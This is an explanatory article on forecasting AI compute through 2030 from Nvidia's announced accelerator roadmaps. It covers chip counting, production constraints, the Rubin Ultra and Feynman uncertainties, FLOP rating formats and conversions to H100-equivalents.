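# Forecasting AI compute through 2030 from announced accelerator roadmaps

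## How a hardware roadmap becomes a compute forecast

AI compute is the arithmetic capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic these models need. Five companies design the great majority of accelerators: Nvidia (the GPU, which began as a graphics processor), Google (the TPU), Amazon (Trainium), AMD, and Huawei in China. By late 2025 the five had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from the research organization Epoch AI. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66% of their computing capacity.

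A compute forecast estimates how much of this capacity the world, or one company, will have at a later date. Chip makers give forecasters some help by announcing accelerators years before they ship. In March 2025, Nvidia named products for 2026 and 2027, and a generation beyond those. But an announcement describes only one machine, so forecasters must also estimate how many will be made and how much useful work each will do once it has electricity. Most of the labor in a forecast goes into these two estimates.

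### What the chips do and how people count them

An accelerator spends most of its time multiplying and adding numbers with a decimal point. Each such operation is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, the most widely used accelerator of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Even at that speed, which no real workload sustains, a single H100 would need about 317 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so developers of the largest models use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once.

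A chip's FLOP/s rating depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number (16 in FP16, 8 in FP8, 4 in FP4). Using fewer bits makes each number less precise but lets the chip process more numbers per second. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the throughput. One chip can therefore have several correct FLOP/s figures, and comparing an old chip's FP16 figure with a new chip's FP4 figure overstates the improvement about fourfold. Forecasters usually convert compute figures to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same rated performance.

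Counting chips is harder than it sounds because "chip" can mean several objects. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes the manufacturing sequence. A factory prints circuits onto a round silicon wafer, usually 300 mm across, then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. Dies that pass testing go into packages. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses a process called CoWoS to join an accelerator's processor to several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in one package, so that data have only a short way to travel. Packages go into servers, and servers go into racks, the cabinets that fill a data center.

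Nvidia has changed what it counts as one GPU. Each accelerator in its Blackwell generation, which began shipping in late 2024, is one package with two processor dies. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that counting the package as one GPU had been a mistake and that Nvidia would now count each die. He therefore introduced the rack for the next generation, Vera Rubin, as "NVLink 144". Nvidia now sells the Vera Rubin rack as the NVL72, with 72 GPUs, so it is counting packages again. These changes also make shipment data harder to interpret. When Huang announced that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, Epoch AI had to interpret this as 3 million packages in its sales methodology. A forecaster who multiplied 6 million by the rated speed of a package would have calculated twice the correct total computing power.

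HBM and advanced packaging (the general name for processes like CoWoS) also limit how many accelerators anyone can make. Accelerators need a large amount of memory beside the processor so that it doesn't have to wait for data. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that each Rubin GPU uses eight HBM stacks, or 576 per rack, and that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month in December 2026. At that rate, Rubin racks alone account for more than 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 HBM stacks a month. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the world's HBM, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most binding constraint on accelerator production as of late 2025.

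Silicon wafers were less of a constraint at first. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that in 2023 accelerators used at most 3% of the capacity of TSMC's two most relevant production lines but most of its advanced packaging capacity. Dean therefore assumed that packaging and HBM would limit growth through 2027. Capacity in each would double every year, less a discount for increasingly difficult manufacturing, which gave growth of about 1.65 times a year. After 2027, Dean expected wafers to become the limit and growth to slow to about 1.25 times a year.

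New capacity takes years to build. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that the Taiwanese firm Kinsus would expand its output of substrates for Nvidia, the bases on which packages sit, to more than 3.5 times the current level. Kinsus plans to begin production in late 2027 and finish the expansion by about the third quarter of 2028. Because of these long lead times, forecasters can learn a good deal from the contracts companies sign now about what those companies can build two years later.

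### Who a roadmap is for

A vendor roadmap is a public list of coming products with the year or half-year in which the maker intends to ship each one. Nvidia presents its roadmap at its GTC conference. In the March 2025 keynote, Jensen Huang explained that customers have to arrange land, power and capital two or three years ahead, so Nvidia shows them its products that far ahead as well (Rev transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*). For example, the Rubin Ultra rack he announced that day for the second half of 2027 was to draw 600 kilowatts, too much for a hall with wiring and cooling built for a much smaller load.

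Suppliers and investors also follow Nvidia's roadmap. In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of the spring 2026 keynote, Huang goes straight from the roadmap to telling makers of copper and optical links that Nvidia needs a lot more capacity from them. VentureBeat's *Nvidia's GTC 2025 keynote* (2025) interpreted the previous year's roadmap as a response to market worries about competition and whether AI spending could last. Peddie's *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* (2026) reported that the headline number of the 2026 speech was $1 trillion in purchase orders for Blackwell and Vera Rubin through 2027.

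Economic research on product announcements can help a forecaster judge how far to believe a roadmap with these audiences. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, treat early announcements as "cheap talk", statements that cost nothing to make and are not binding. They show that in a model where the seller has a reputation to protect, such talk can still convey part of the truth. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* models an established firm that faces a possible rival, and finds that the firm may announce a product untruthfully to discourage the rival from developing its own.

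Nvidia's roadmap has some credibility because the company has commercial reasons not to exaggerate it. Its customers spend billions on buildings that have to fit the announced racks, and Nvidia has signed supply contracts. Praising next year's chip also gives buyers a reason to delay buying this year's, a problem Huang acknowledged in 2025 when he joked that he was Nvidia's "chief revenue destroyer". Nvidia also met the central date in its 2025 roadmap. Huang promised Vera Rubin for the second half of 2026, and Nvidia reports that volume shipments began in the third quarter.

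The bias shows more in what Nvidia leaves out. In July 2026 the company described its roadmap as intact and promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin. As Shilov (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, it did not address rumors that Kyber, the new rack design for Rubin Ultra, had slipped from 2027 to 2028. Companies have reason to announce good news early and delay confirming bad news. It therefore seems sensible to treat an announced date as the earliest likely one, and to trust a roadmap's description of a product more than its timing for volume shipments.

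### From announcement to training run

Three relations connect the roadmap to the figures that people want in the end.

Compute shipped = units shipped × rated performance per unit.

Installed compute = last year's installed compute + newly shipped compute that has come online − retired compute.

Computation available to a training run = installed compute × share × utilization × time.

Installed compute means accelerators that have power and are ready to use. Share is the fraction of them that one developer gives to one run, and utilization is the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves. The roadmap supplies only rated performance and a date, so the other inputs have to come from other sources. For example, Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's past unit shipments by dividing its AI chip revenue by average chip prices.

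This example uses invented numbers to get from chip shipments to the compute used in a training run. Makers ship 1 million accelerators in a year, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for a total of 10²¹ FLOP/s. At the end of December, a fifth of the chips are still in warehouses waiting for power, so only 0.8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s has come online. Operators worldwide began the year with 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and scrapped 0.1 × 10²¹ of old hardware, which leaves 2.0 × 10²¹ FLOP/s installed. One developer uses 5% of this, or 10²⁰ FLOP/s, for a single training run. At 40% utilization, the run averages 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, so it performs about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

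Halving the utilization or the share halves the size of the training run. Shipments would be halved if, for example, the million "GPUs" turned out to be dies, two to a package, and the rating was for a package. Installed compute would then fall only from 2.0 to 1.6 × 10²¹, because the older chips are still there. The older chips would offset less of the error if the forecast repeated it in the following years.

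A forecast of one company's compute depends on its share of the world's total, which tends to get less attention than it deserves. Dean projected that the leading AI company's compute would grow 40-fold by December 2027, because the world's total would grow about 10-fold and the company's share of it about 4-fold. Ownership is a poor guide to share, since some of the largest users rent their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore counts what each developer uses separately from what it owns.

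### Flow and stock

A year's shipments are a flow and installed compute is a stock, like the water running into a bath and the water already in it. Headlines mix the two up, and the gap between them is large. Dean's forecast of April 2025 has both, in millions of H100e (the rows add up only roughly):

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced during the year (flow) | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
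| Available in total (stock) | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

More than half of the 2027 stock is less than a year old because shipments are growing so fast. If shipments have grown by a factor *g* every year for a long time, the latest year accounts for 1 − 1/*g* of everything ever shipped. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. With *g* at 2.5, the last twelve months account for 60% of the total and the last two years for 84%.

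Old chips therefore matter little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, leaves out retirements on the grounds that they probably have only a small effect on the cumulative total. A delay to the newest generation matters much more, because those chips provide most of the compute. The stock also keeps rising after annual shipments level off. If production in 2028 only matched Dean's figure for 2027, shipments would not grow, but the stock would still rise from 100 to 160 million H100e.

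Sales data can also overstate installed compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported a cumulative total of more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, but this counts chips that makers had sold or delivered, some of which were still waiting for a building or a grid connection. For the chips it covers, the total is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a measurement.

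### Who makes these forecasts, and for what

Banks and industry analysts estimate chip volumes and prices, largely for investors. Much of the public work on total compute comes from Epoch AI, which draws on those estimates and on company accounts. Epoch AI updates its figures often. Its *AI chips* page lists new versions of its sales, hardware and import databases in November 2026 alone.

One group of users, which Dean's forecast serves, wants to know when AI will reach some level of ability. *AI 2027* required estimates of how large a training run a leading company could afford in 2027, and how many copies of its models it could run, as a basis for any claims about what those models might do.

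Power planners need the same forecast in watts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year, even though computation per watt had improved 1.34-fold each year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, drew about 300 megawatts. If the trends continue, the leading system of June 2030 will need 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts of power, and its hardware will cost $200 billion. Nobody can order that much electricity at a year's notice, so even a rough forecast is useful to a utility.

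Compute forecasts also matter to lawmakers, because some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks"; the invented run above would use 35 times that amount. More models pass a fixed threshold each year as compute gets cheaper and more plentiful. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of over 200 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, by 2030, with 61 in a conservative scenario and 528 in an aggressive one. The first model known to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

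Those scenarios start from what developers might spend, while a roadmap forecast starts from what factories can make, and the two have to be reconciled. When Epoch AI added up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need in 2030, the totals for the median and aggressive scenarios were unreasonably high, so it cut the assumed investment in the largest runs.

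## Reading the Rubin, Rubin Ultra and Feynman roadmap

A keynote slide usually gives a product's name, a half-year and one or two performance figures for a whole rack. A forecaster needs those figures per package, because shipment estimates are given in packages. In March 2025, Nvidia listed the Vera Rubin rack at 3.6 exaflops at FP4 and 1.2 exaflops at FP8. (An exaflops is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and a petaflops, or PF, is a thousandth of that.) The rack holds 72 packages, so each should reach 50 PF at FP4 and about 17 PF at FP8. The 144 then in the rack's name was the number of dies, so dividing by 144 instead gives the figures for a single die.

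It also helps to record who made each claim and whether the product exists yet. For the products on Nvidia's roadmap, the position in December 2026 is:

| Product | Promised for | Dies per package | FP4 per package | FP8 per package | Memory | Rack | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra (B300) | 2025 | 2 | 15 PF | about 5 PF | 288 GB | Oberon, 72 packages | Shipping |
| Rubin | second half of 2026 | 2 | 50 PF sparse, 35 PF dense | 17.5 PF | 288 GB | Oberon, 72 packages | Shipping in volume |
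| Rubin Ultra, as Nvidia announced it | second half of 2027 | 4 | 100 PF | about 35 PF | 1 TB | Kyber, 144 packages | Nvidia confirms 2027; design in doubt |
| Rubin Ultra, as analysts describe it | 2027 | 2 | about 50 PF | about 17.5 PF | about 0.5 TB | Oberon, 72 packages; Kyber in 2028 | Unconfirmed |
| Feynman | 2028 | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | custom HBM, amount not disclosed | Kyber, 144 packages, and larger groups | Date and a few features only |

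The Rubin row follows Nvidia's specification page, which gives a sparse FP4 figure, assuming the chip can skip some of the multiplications, and a dense one, assuming it does them all. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* supplies most of the figures for Blackwell Ultra and the original Rubin Ultra. Two of the FP8 entries are inferences. The Blackwell Ultra entry is about 5 petaflops because Nvidia advertised the Rubin rack as 3.3 times as fast as the Blackwell Ultra rack. The entry for the four-die Rubin Ultra is based on its having twice as many dies as Rubin.

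The empty Feynman cells should stay empty, and any estimates should go in a separate column so that readers don't mistake them for figures Nvidia announced.

### How the roadmap changed between versions

Old versions of a roadmap are worth keeping because the changes between versions are the best evidence of how far to trust the current one. The Next Platform traces Nvidia's current series of roadmaps to a financial presentation in late 2023, which revealed the company's plan to release new products every year. The names it gave for 2025, such as X100 and GX200, turned out to be placeholders for Blackwell. The June 2024 version extended to 2027 and introduced Rubin. In March 2025 Nvidia added 2028 and Feynman. The version shown at GTC in March 2026 added detail but no new year.

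A forecaster who entered Rubin's rated peak speed in March 2025 would have had to correct it by only about 5%. The rack's FP8 speed rose from 1.2 to 1.26 exaflops. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis put Rubin's dense FP4 speed at 33.3 petaflops in its account of a related chip, and Nvidia now gives 35.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data move between the HBM and the processor, changed much more. Lockwood lists 13 terabytes per second (TB/s) from the March 2025 announcement among the rack totals, but this must be the figure for one package, since the rack now has 1,400 TB/s. SemiAnalysis later gave 20.5 TB/s per package, and Tom's Hardware reported 22 when Huang launched the product in January 2026. Nvidia's current page lists 19.2. The bandwidth of the links between GPUs also fell, from the 260 TB/s per rack reported in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production* to 216 now.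 These changes don't affect peak FLOP/s, but they may affect how much of that peak a real workload achieves.

Some products disappear from a roadmap without announcement. In September 2025 Nvidia unveiled the Rubin CPX, an accelerator for very long inputs that was due at the end of 2026. A rack combining it with ordinary Rubin GPUs was rated at 8 exaflops, according to TechSpot, more than twice the rating of the standard rack. Six months later, the CPX was missing from the roadmap. According to The Next Platform, it may be too early to rule it out, but a forecast that assumed 8 exaflops per rack for late 2026 would have needed revision.

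A product name can also stay the same while its meaning changes. In March 2025, "NVL576" meant one Kyber rack with 144 packages of four dies each, and outlets such as TweakTown reported 576 GPUs (*NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*). Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) explain in *Nvidia*, SemiAnalysis's review of GTC 2026, that a year later the name meant eight Oberon racks with 72 packages each.

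### The Rubin Ultra redesign

Nvidia originally planned for Rubin Ultra to have four processor dies in a package instead of Rubin's two. This package would have been hard to make because each die is close to the largest size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and Nvidia would have had to join and cool four of them along with 16 stacks of memory.

Doubts about the four-die Rubin Ultra were public by April 1, 2026, when TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relayed a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times that foundry planning still centered on two dies. In June, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version. Tom's Hardware attributed the decision to concern about whether the design could be manufactured, and Schilling's *Probleme beim Packaging* also attributed it to packaging problems.

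A second report, on July 6, concerned the Kyber rack. SemiAnalysis said that problems manufacturing its midplane had delayed Kyber by more than 12 months, to 2028. The midplane is a large circuit board that was to replace the thousands of copper cables linking GPUs in the Oberon rack. Computing trays plug into one side and switch trays into the other. *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, by 龙, gives the fullest account of SemiAnalysis's posts and of the engineering. The board has 78 layers, which the manufacturer makes by pressing three 26-layer boards together, and its copper lines are at most 25 micrometers wide. Doing the same job with cables would take more than 20,000.

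Nvidia had also worked on a stopgap that placed two Oberon racks back to back. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia dropped the idea after cloud companies objected to the odd design and its maintenance needs. The eight-rack NVL576 might be late too, or ship only in small numbers, because it depends on co-packaged optics (CPO), which put optical links in the same package as the switch chip and are still difficult to produce.

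Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact, but James noted in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) that it was unclear whether the company meant the original roadmap or a revised one. In *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, Tu (2026) treated the reply as a denial and quoted suppliers in Taiwan who thought a Kyber delay was unlikely to change the chip roadmap.

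The position in November was similar. On November 17, five days after Huang's resignation, interim chief executive Colette Kress said in Nvidia's quarterly results that "our roadmap is on track". On that day's investor call, the company put Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, adds that Nvidia's supply agreements extend to the end of the decade. All of these statements would be true whether Rubin Ultra is a two-die product in today's Oberon rack or the product Huang described in 2025.

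Most coverage of the analysts' reports repeats SemiAnalysis, so it counts as one source. The two-die design has some separate support from a Commercial Times report published about two months earlier. Only SemiAnalysis has reported the Kyber delay, though it gives a specific cause. It seems reasonable to use the two-die Rubin Ultra as the base case and to treat a Kyber delay as more likely than not.

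Wccftech reads the redesign more optimistically. It expects Nvidia to keep the announced performance by mounting two-die packages on the board in a "2+2" arrangement, with four packages in each Kyber server. Patel and colleagues describe a 2025 prototype with two packages per server and 72 servers per rack, and a 2026 version with four packages per server but only 36 servers per rack. With two dies in each package instead of four, the new server would have the same eight dies as the old one, but the rack would have 288 instead of 576. Wccftech may therefore be right that each server keeps its performance, but a rack would deliver about 7 exaflops instead of 15.

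If Rubin Ultra ships in Oberon racks with 72 two-die packages, the figure falls further, to about 3.6 exaflops, the same as the FP4 rating of the Rubin racks Nvidia is selling now. Rubin Ultra's main advantage would then be its newer memory, and a forecaster should assume little or no gain in peak speed for 2027.

World compute would fall by much less than these rack figures suggest. If the number of dies limits Nvidia's output, halving the dies per package roughly doubles the number of packages it can make. Patel and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that TSMC's 3-nanometer production, which makes these dies, was already capping the supply of accelerators. TrendForce described demand for that production as intact despite the two-die design, and SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to make up the difference by selling many more Oberon racks. A forecaster who halves the rating of Rubin Ultra but keeps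 a unit estimate made for the four-die package will predict half the compute that the same number of dies provides.

The chips themselves can still ship on time if Kyber is late. The delay mostly limits how many GPUs can work as one tightly linked group, which matters for the speed of very large models. James notes that it leaves Nvidia without a proven way to extend Rubin Ultra beyond the Oberon rack.

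### Which launch date to enter

Vera Rubin has several correct dates because each marks a different milestone. Huang launched it in January 2026. By the beginning of April, TrendForce described Rubin as moving into mass production. Volume deliveries began in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Nvidia's November call. That quarter started more than six months after the launch.

Chip launch terms are loosely defined, which benefits the companies using them. "Available" usually means that customers can order a product or that some have received the first systems, so a few racks are enough to justify the term. "In production" means that factories are making the chips, but finished racks arrive in useful quantities months later. "Full production" sounds more definite but doesn't commit the company to a specific number. Nvidia's Rubin page describes the product in one place as "now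 in full production" and in another as still ramping into it.

"Shipping in volume" is the most useful of these terms because sales figures can confirm it. Eastmoney's transcript puts the Rubin platform's revenue at almost $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments.

Cloud companies use "production" differently, to mean that machines are running customers' work. Kerravala uses the word this way in reporting that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell systems took. These times measure installation and give no information about manufacturing.

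The right start date for a shipment forecast is the first quarter of volume deliveries. Even then, the new product replaces the old one gradually. Rubin accounted for less than a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue in the October quarter. If its share rose to half in the following quarter, and the year's four quarters were equal in size, Rubin would account for about 17% of the year's revenue. A forecaster who switched all of Nvidia's output to Rubin on July 1 would have put that share at 50%.

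Forecasters can also misdate growth if they read Nvidia's fiscal years as calendar years. The October 2026 quarter was the third of fiscal 2027, so the 75% growth that the company forecasts for fiscal 2028 refers mostly to calendar 2027.

For Rubin Ultra, this pattern suggests that "second half of 2027" means a first volume quarter near the end of that year, with most of the product's contribution coming in 2028. A forecast should also add an allowance for delay. The roadmap lists Feynman only for 2028, without specifying a half or quarter. If Feynman follows the same pattern, it will make up a small part of shipments that year and matter mainly in 2029 and 2030.

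### Filling the Feynman row

Nvidia says Feynman will stack dies and use custom HBM, and that optical links will join eight Kyber racks into a group of 1,152 GPUs. Patel and colleagues expect Feynman to use TSMC's A16 process, which is more advanced than the 3-nanometer process used for Rubin, and hybrid bonding, which joins stacked dies directly through their copper contacts. They warn that the plans for the 1,152-GPU system are highly likely to change. These details don't include Feynman's throughput, so forecasters have to estimate it.

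The quickest way to estimate Feynman's performance is to extrapolate from earlier generations. At dense FP4, Blackwell's B200 has 10 petaflops per package and Rubin has 35, a gain of 3.5 times. The same gain again would give Feynman about 122 petaflops. Comparing Rubin's sparse figure of 50 with the B200's dense 10 would give a gain of 5 times and put Feynman at 250 petaflops, but part of that gain comes from switching from dense to sparse.

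The choice of number format matters just as much. Nvidia's H100 delivers about 1 petaflops at FP16 with one die, and Rubin delivers 4 petaflops with two dies. FP16 performance per die therefore doubled over two generations, growing about 1.4 times per generation. Most of the recent growth at FP4 must therefore have come from giving more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic, and Nvidia may not be able to do that again on the same scale.

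A second method starts from the amount of silicon in the package. The Next Platform reasons that Feynman will use a process of 2 nanometers or smaller and new lithography machines (high-NA EUV), which can print dies of at most 429 square millimeters, half the present limit of 858. It concludes that a package will have at least eight dies. Eight is twice the number in Rubin Ultra, but eight dies of 429 square millimeters have the same total area as four of 858. If Nvidia did give up that much silicon in one package in 2026 because it was too hard to make, it may not manage it in 2028 either. The estimate also depends on Nvidia using the new machines.

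Combining the two methods gives a grid of dense FP4 petaflops. The rows are the amount of silicon in the package, and the columns are the improvement over Rubin in speed per unit of silicon.

| Processor silicon in the package | Gain of 1.4 times | Gain of 3.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| As much as Rubin (two full-size dies) | 49 | 122 |
| Twice as much (four full-size dies, or eight half-size) | 98 | 245 |

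The highest estimate is five times the lowest. A central figure of around 100 petaflops, close to three times Rubin's, is defensible, but so are 70 and 150. Die stacking could take the result outside the grid. Stacking only memory cache would free some area on the main die for arithmetic. The Next Platform raises the possibility that Nvidia will also stack processor dies, which would fit more silicon into the same footprint but make it harder to cool.

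A forecast of total compute is less uncertain than the grid suggests. As with Rubin Ultra, a package with twice the silicon uses twice the wafer area, so Nvidia could make only about half as many. If wafers are the limit, as Dean expected after 2027, the difference between the rows largely cancels out, leaving the factor of 2.5 between the columns. It cancels only if the forecaster assumes the same package size when estimating units and throughput.

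The roadmap ends with Feynman, two years before the end of a forecast to 2030. The Next Platform expects a "Feynman Ultra", which Huang did not mention at GTC 2026. If Nvidia keeps its present rhythm, a new generation would follow in 2030, but it would probably ship too late to add much compute by the end of that year. A Feynman Ultra in 2029 would matter more, but it may not be much faster than Feynman, since the reported design of Rubin Ultra adds memory to Rubin but very little peak speed.

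## Choosing which FLOP figure to count

Nvidia publishes seven speeds for a single Rubin package, and the highest is about 1,500 times the lowest. All seven are correct, but they differ in number format and in whether the chip may skip part of the work. The choice among them affects every later figure in a forecast. Nvidia rates an example data center with 40,000 Rubin GPUs at 160 exaflops in FP16, 700 in FP8 and 2,000 in FP4. The site is equivalent to about 162,000 H100s when both are measured in FP16, and about 354,000 when both are measured in FP8. Dividing the site's FP4 speed by the H100's FP8 speed gives about a million.

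### What goes into a rating

A peak rating is the product of a chip's design constants and doesn't depend on the workload. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, calculates it for the H100 at 16 bits. Each tensor core, the circuit that multiplies matrices, does 512 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle. Each step counts as two operations, and the chip has 528 tensor cores, so it does 540,672 operations per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles a second, that is 989 teraflops (TF), where one teraflops is a thousandth of a petaflops.

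The table gives ratings per package in petaflops. The B200 and B300 are the two versions of Blackwell, as fitted in NVL72 racks. Where Nvidia publishes only a sparse rating, the table's dense figure is half that rating.

| | FP16, dense | FP8, dense | FP4, dense | FP4, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | none | none |
| B200 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Rubin | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 50 |

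Halving the bits doubles the speed of the H100 and the B200, but this rule fails for the newer chips. Rubin is more than four times as fast in FP8 as in FP16, and the B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8.

These gaps result from Nvidia's design choices. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, attribute Rubin's 3.5-fold gain over the B200 in FP4 to 1.4 times as many processing blocks, a 25% faster clock and tensor cores twice as wide. The doubled width applies only to FP4 and FP8, so the FP16 rating rose only 1.6-fold. The B300 improved on the B200 only in FP4. Nvidia removed many of the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific computing needs and AI mostly doesn't, and used the space for FP4 and FP6 (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025, *NVIDIA GTC 2025*). SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms that FP8 and 16-bit speeds did not change. A forecaster who counts in FP8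 will therefore see no progress between the B200 and the B300.

"8-bit performance" has to mean the faster of INT8, a format for whole numbers, and FP8. Older accelerators did their 8-bit work in INT8, and the H100 is equally fast in both formats, but Nvidia has since cut INT8 performance severely. Its INT8 rating for a Blackwell rack fell from 720 petaops in the B200 version to 24 in the B300 version, and Tom's Hardware lists Rubin at 250 INT8 teraops per package, an eighth of the H100's rate.

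### Dense, sparse, training, inference

A sparse rating assumes that the chip can skip multiplications by zero. From the H100 to Blackwell, Nvidia's sparse ratings relied on 2:4 structured sparsity, which requires two of every four values in a matrix to be zero. This doubles the rating, although Lockwood notes that the chip isn't doing any more arithmetic.

Nvidia's H100 specifications list 1,979 teraflops for FP16 and 3,958 for FP8, with an asterisk noting that both figures assume sparsity. The dense figures are 989 for FP16 and 1,979 for FP8. Because 1,979 is both the sparse FP16 rating and the dense FP8 rating, anyone who finds the number without a label can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

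Hardly anyone used structured sparsity, which forces half the values to zero and, according to Chu and colleagues, made models less accurate. AMD dropped it from the low-precision formats of its MI355X to save chip area. Sparse ratings can also hide progress. The B200 and B300 are both rated at 20 petaflops for sparse FP4, but the B300's dense FP4 rating is 50% higher.

Rubin's 50 petaflops figure depends on a newer method, in which the chip skips zeros it finds in the data passing through, without forcing any other value to zero. Nvidia claims that most models need no changes to benefit, according to ServeTheHome's report from the 2026 Hot Chips conference. But the gain depends on how many zeros the data contains. Chu and colleagues expect the method to be used more widely than the old one, but report that many engineers are skeptical and that the 50 petaflops figure may turn out to be purely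 marketing. Until someone measures the gain on real models, 35 petaflops is the safer figure.

Even specialists mislabeled Rubin's FP4 figure at first. In March 2025, both Patel and colleagues and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* described it as dense. The error was hard to spot from the numbers because the FP4 rating was three times the FP8 rating, which is also the true dense ratio on the B300.

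Nvidia's "training" and "inference" (running a finished model) ratings describe the same hardware. On the current Rubin page, "NVFP4 training" is the tensor cores' dense rating and "NVFP4 inference" is their sparse rating, where NVFP4 is Nvidia's version of FP4. The number format used for the "training" rating has also changed. In March 2025, Nvidia rated the rack at 1.2 exaflops for training, in FP8. It now lists 1.26 exaflops for FP8 training and 2.52 for FP4 training, so a reader who compares the old FP8 figure with the new FP4 one could wrongly conclude that the rack doubled in speed before it shipped.

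Sometimes a label is wrong. The specifications for Nvidia's DGX GB300 rack list FP8 performance as 720 petaflops "without sparsity", or 10 petaflops per package. The March 2025 roadmap gave 0.36 exaflops for the same 72 packages, or 5 petaflops each, which matches both Lockwood's table of B300 ratings and the B200 figure. The 720 is almost certainly the sparse rating, and a forecast that treated it as dense would double the FP8 computing power of every B300.

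### Two ways of converting to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI converts a chip to H100 equivalents (H100e) by dividing its dense 8-bit rating by the H100's 1,979 teraflops. A B200 in an NVL72 rack counts as 2.53 H100e, and Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 teraflops, counts as 0.66. If a chip has a higher rating in a longer format than at 8 bits, Epoch uses the highest such rating instead. It doesn't count FP4 ratings.

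Dean uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is the speed in teraflops multiplied by the number of bits in the format. The H100 scores 1,979 × 8 in FP8 and 989 × 16 in FP16, both about 15,800. TPP is meant to give a chip the same score in every format, but this works only if speed doubles whenever the number of bits halves. The Rubin package scores 140,000 in FP4 and FP8 but only 64,000 in FP16, so a TPP figure needs to state its format, which is usually the one with the highest score.

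US export law also uses TPP. Export Compliance Daily describes a rule that requires a license for chips scoring 4,800 or more and sets lower limits for chips with high performance for their area. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register uses a limit of 21,000 together with one on memory bandwidth. Dean adapted the idea to decide which chips to count in the world total, leaving out those that score below 4,000 or have less than 4 points per square millimeter of die.

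The inputs for Nvidia's chips are at least public. For Cambricon's Siyuan 590, a Chinese accelerator, Epoch AI found 512 teraops in INT8, 345 teraflops in FP16, and an analyst's total processing performance (TPP) figure of 4,493. Depending on which figure is used, the chip equals 0.26 to 0.35 H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI uses 0.26.

Conversions based on peak arithmetic can't capture differences in memory or software, so two fleets with the same H100e total could serve users at quite different speeds. Epoch AI describes its H100e figures as approximate and most accurate for training, which is usually limited by arithmetic.

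### Rubin, converted several ways

The March 2025 rack figures work out to 16.7 petaflops per package in FP8 and 50 in FP4. Dividing the FP8 figure by the H100's 1.979 petaflops gives 8.4 H100e. The FP4 figure gives a TPP of 50,000 × 4 = 200,000, or 12.6 H100e. Dividing the 50 petaflops directly by the H100's FP8 speed gives about 25 H100e.

With Nvidia's current specifications, the results are as follows:

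| Method | March 2025 figures | Current figures |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 against FP16 | not published | 4.0 |
| FP8 against FP8 (Epoch AI's method) | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| TPP in FP4 | 12.6 | 8.8 |
| Dense FP4 against the H100's FP8 | not published | 17.7 |
| Sparse FP4 against the H100's FP8 | 25.3 | 25.3 |

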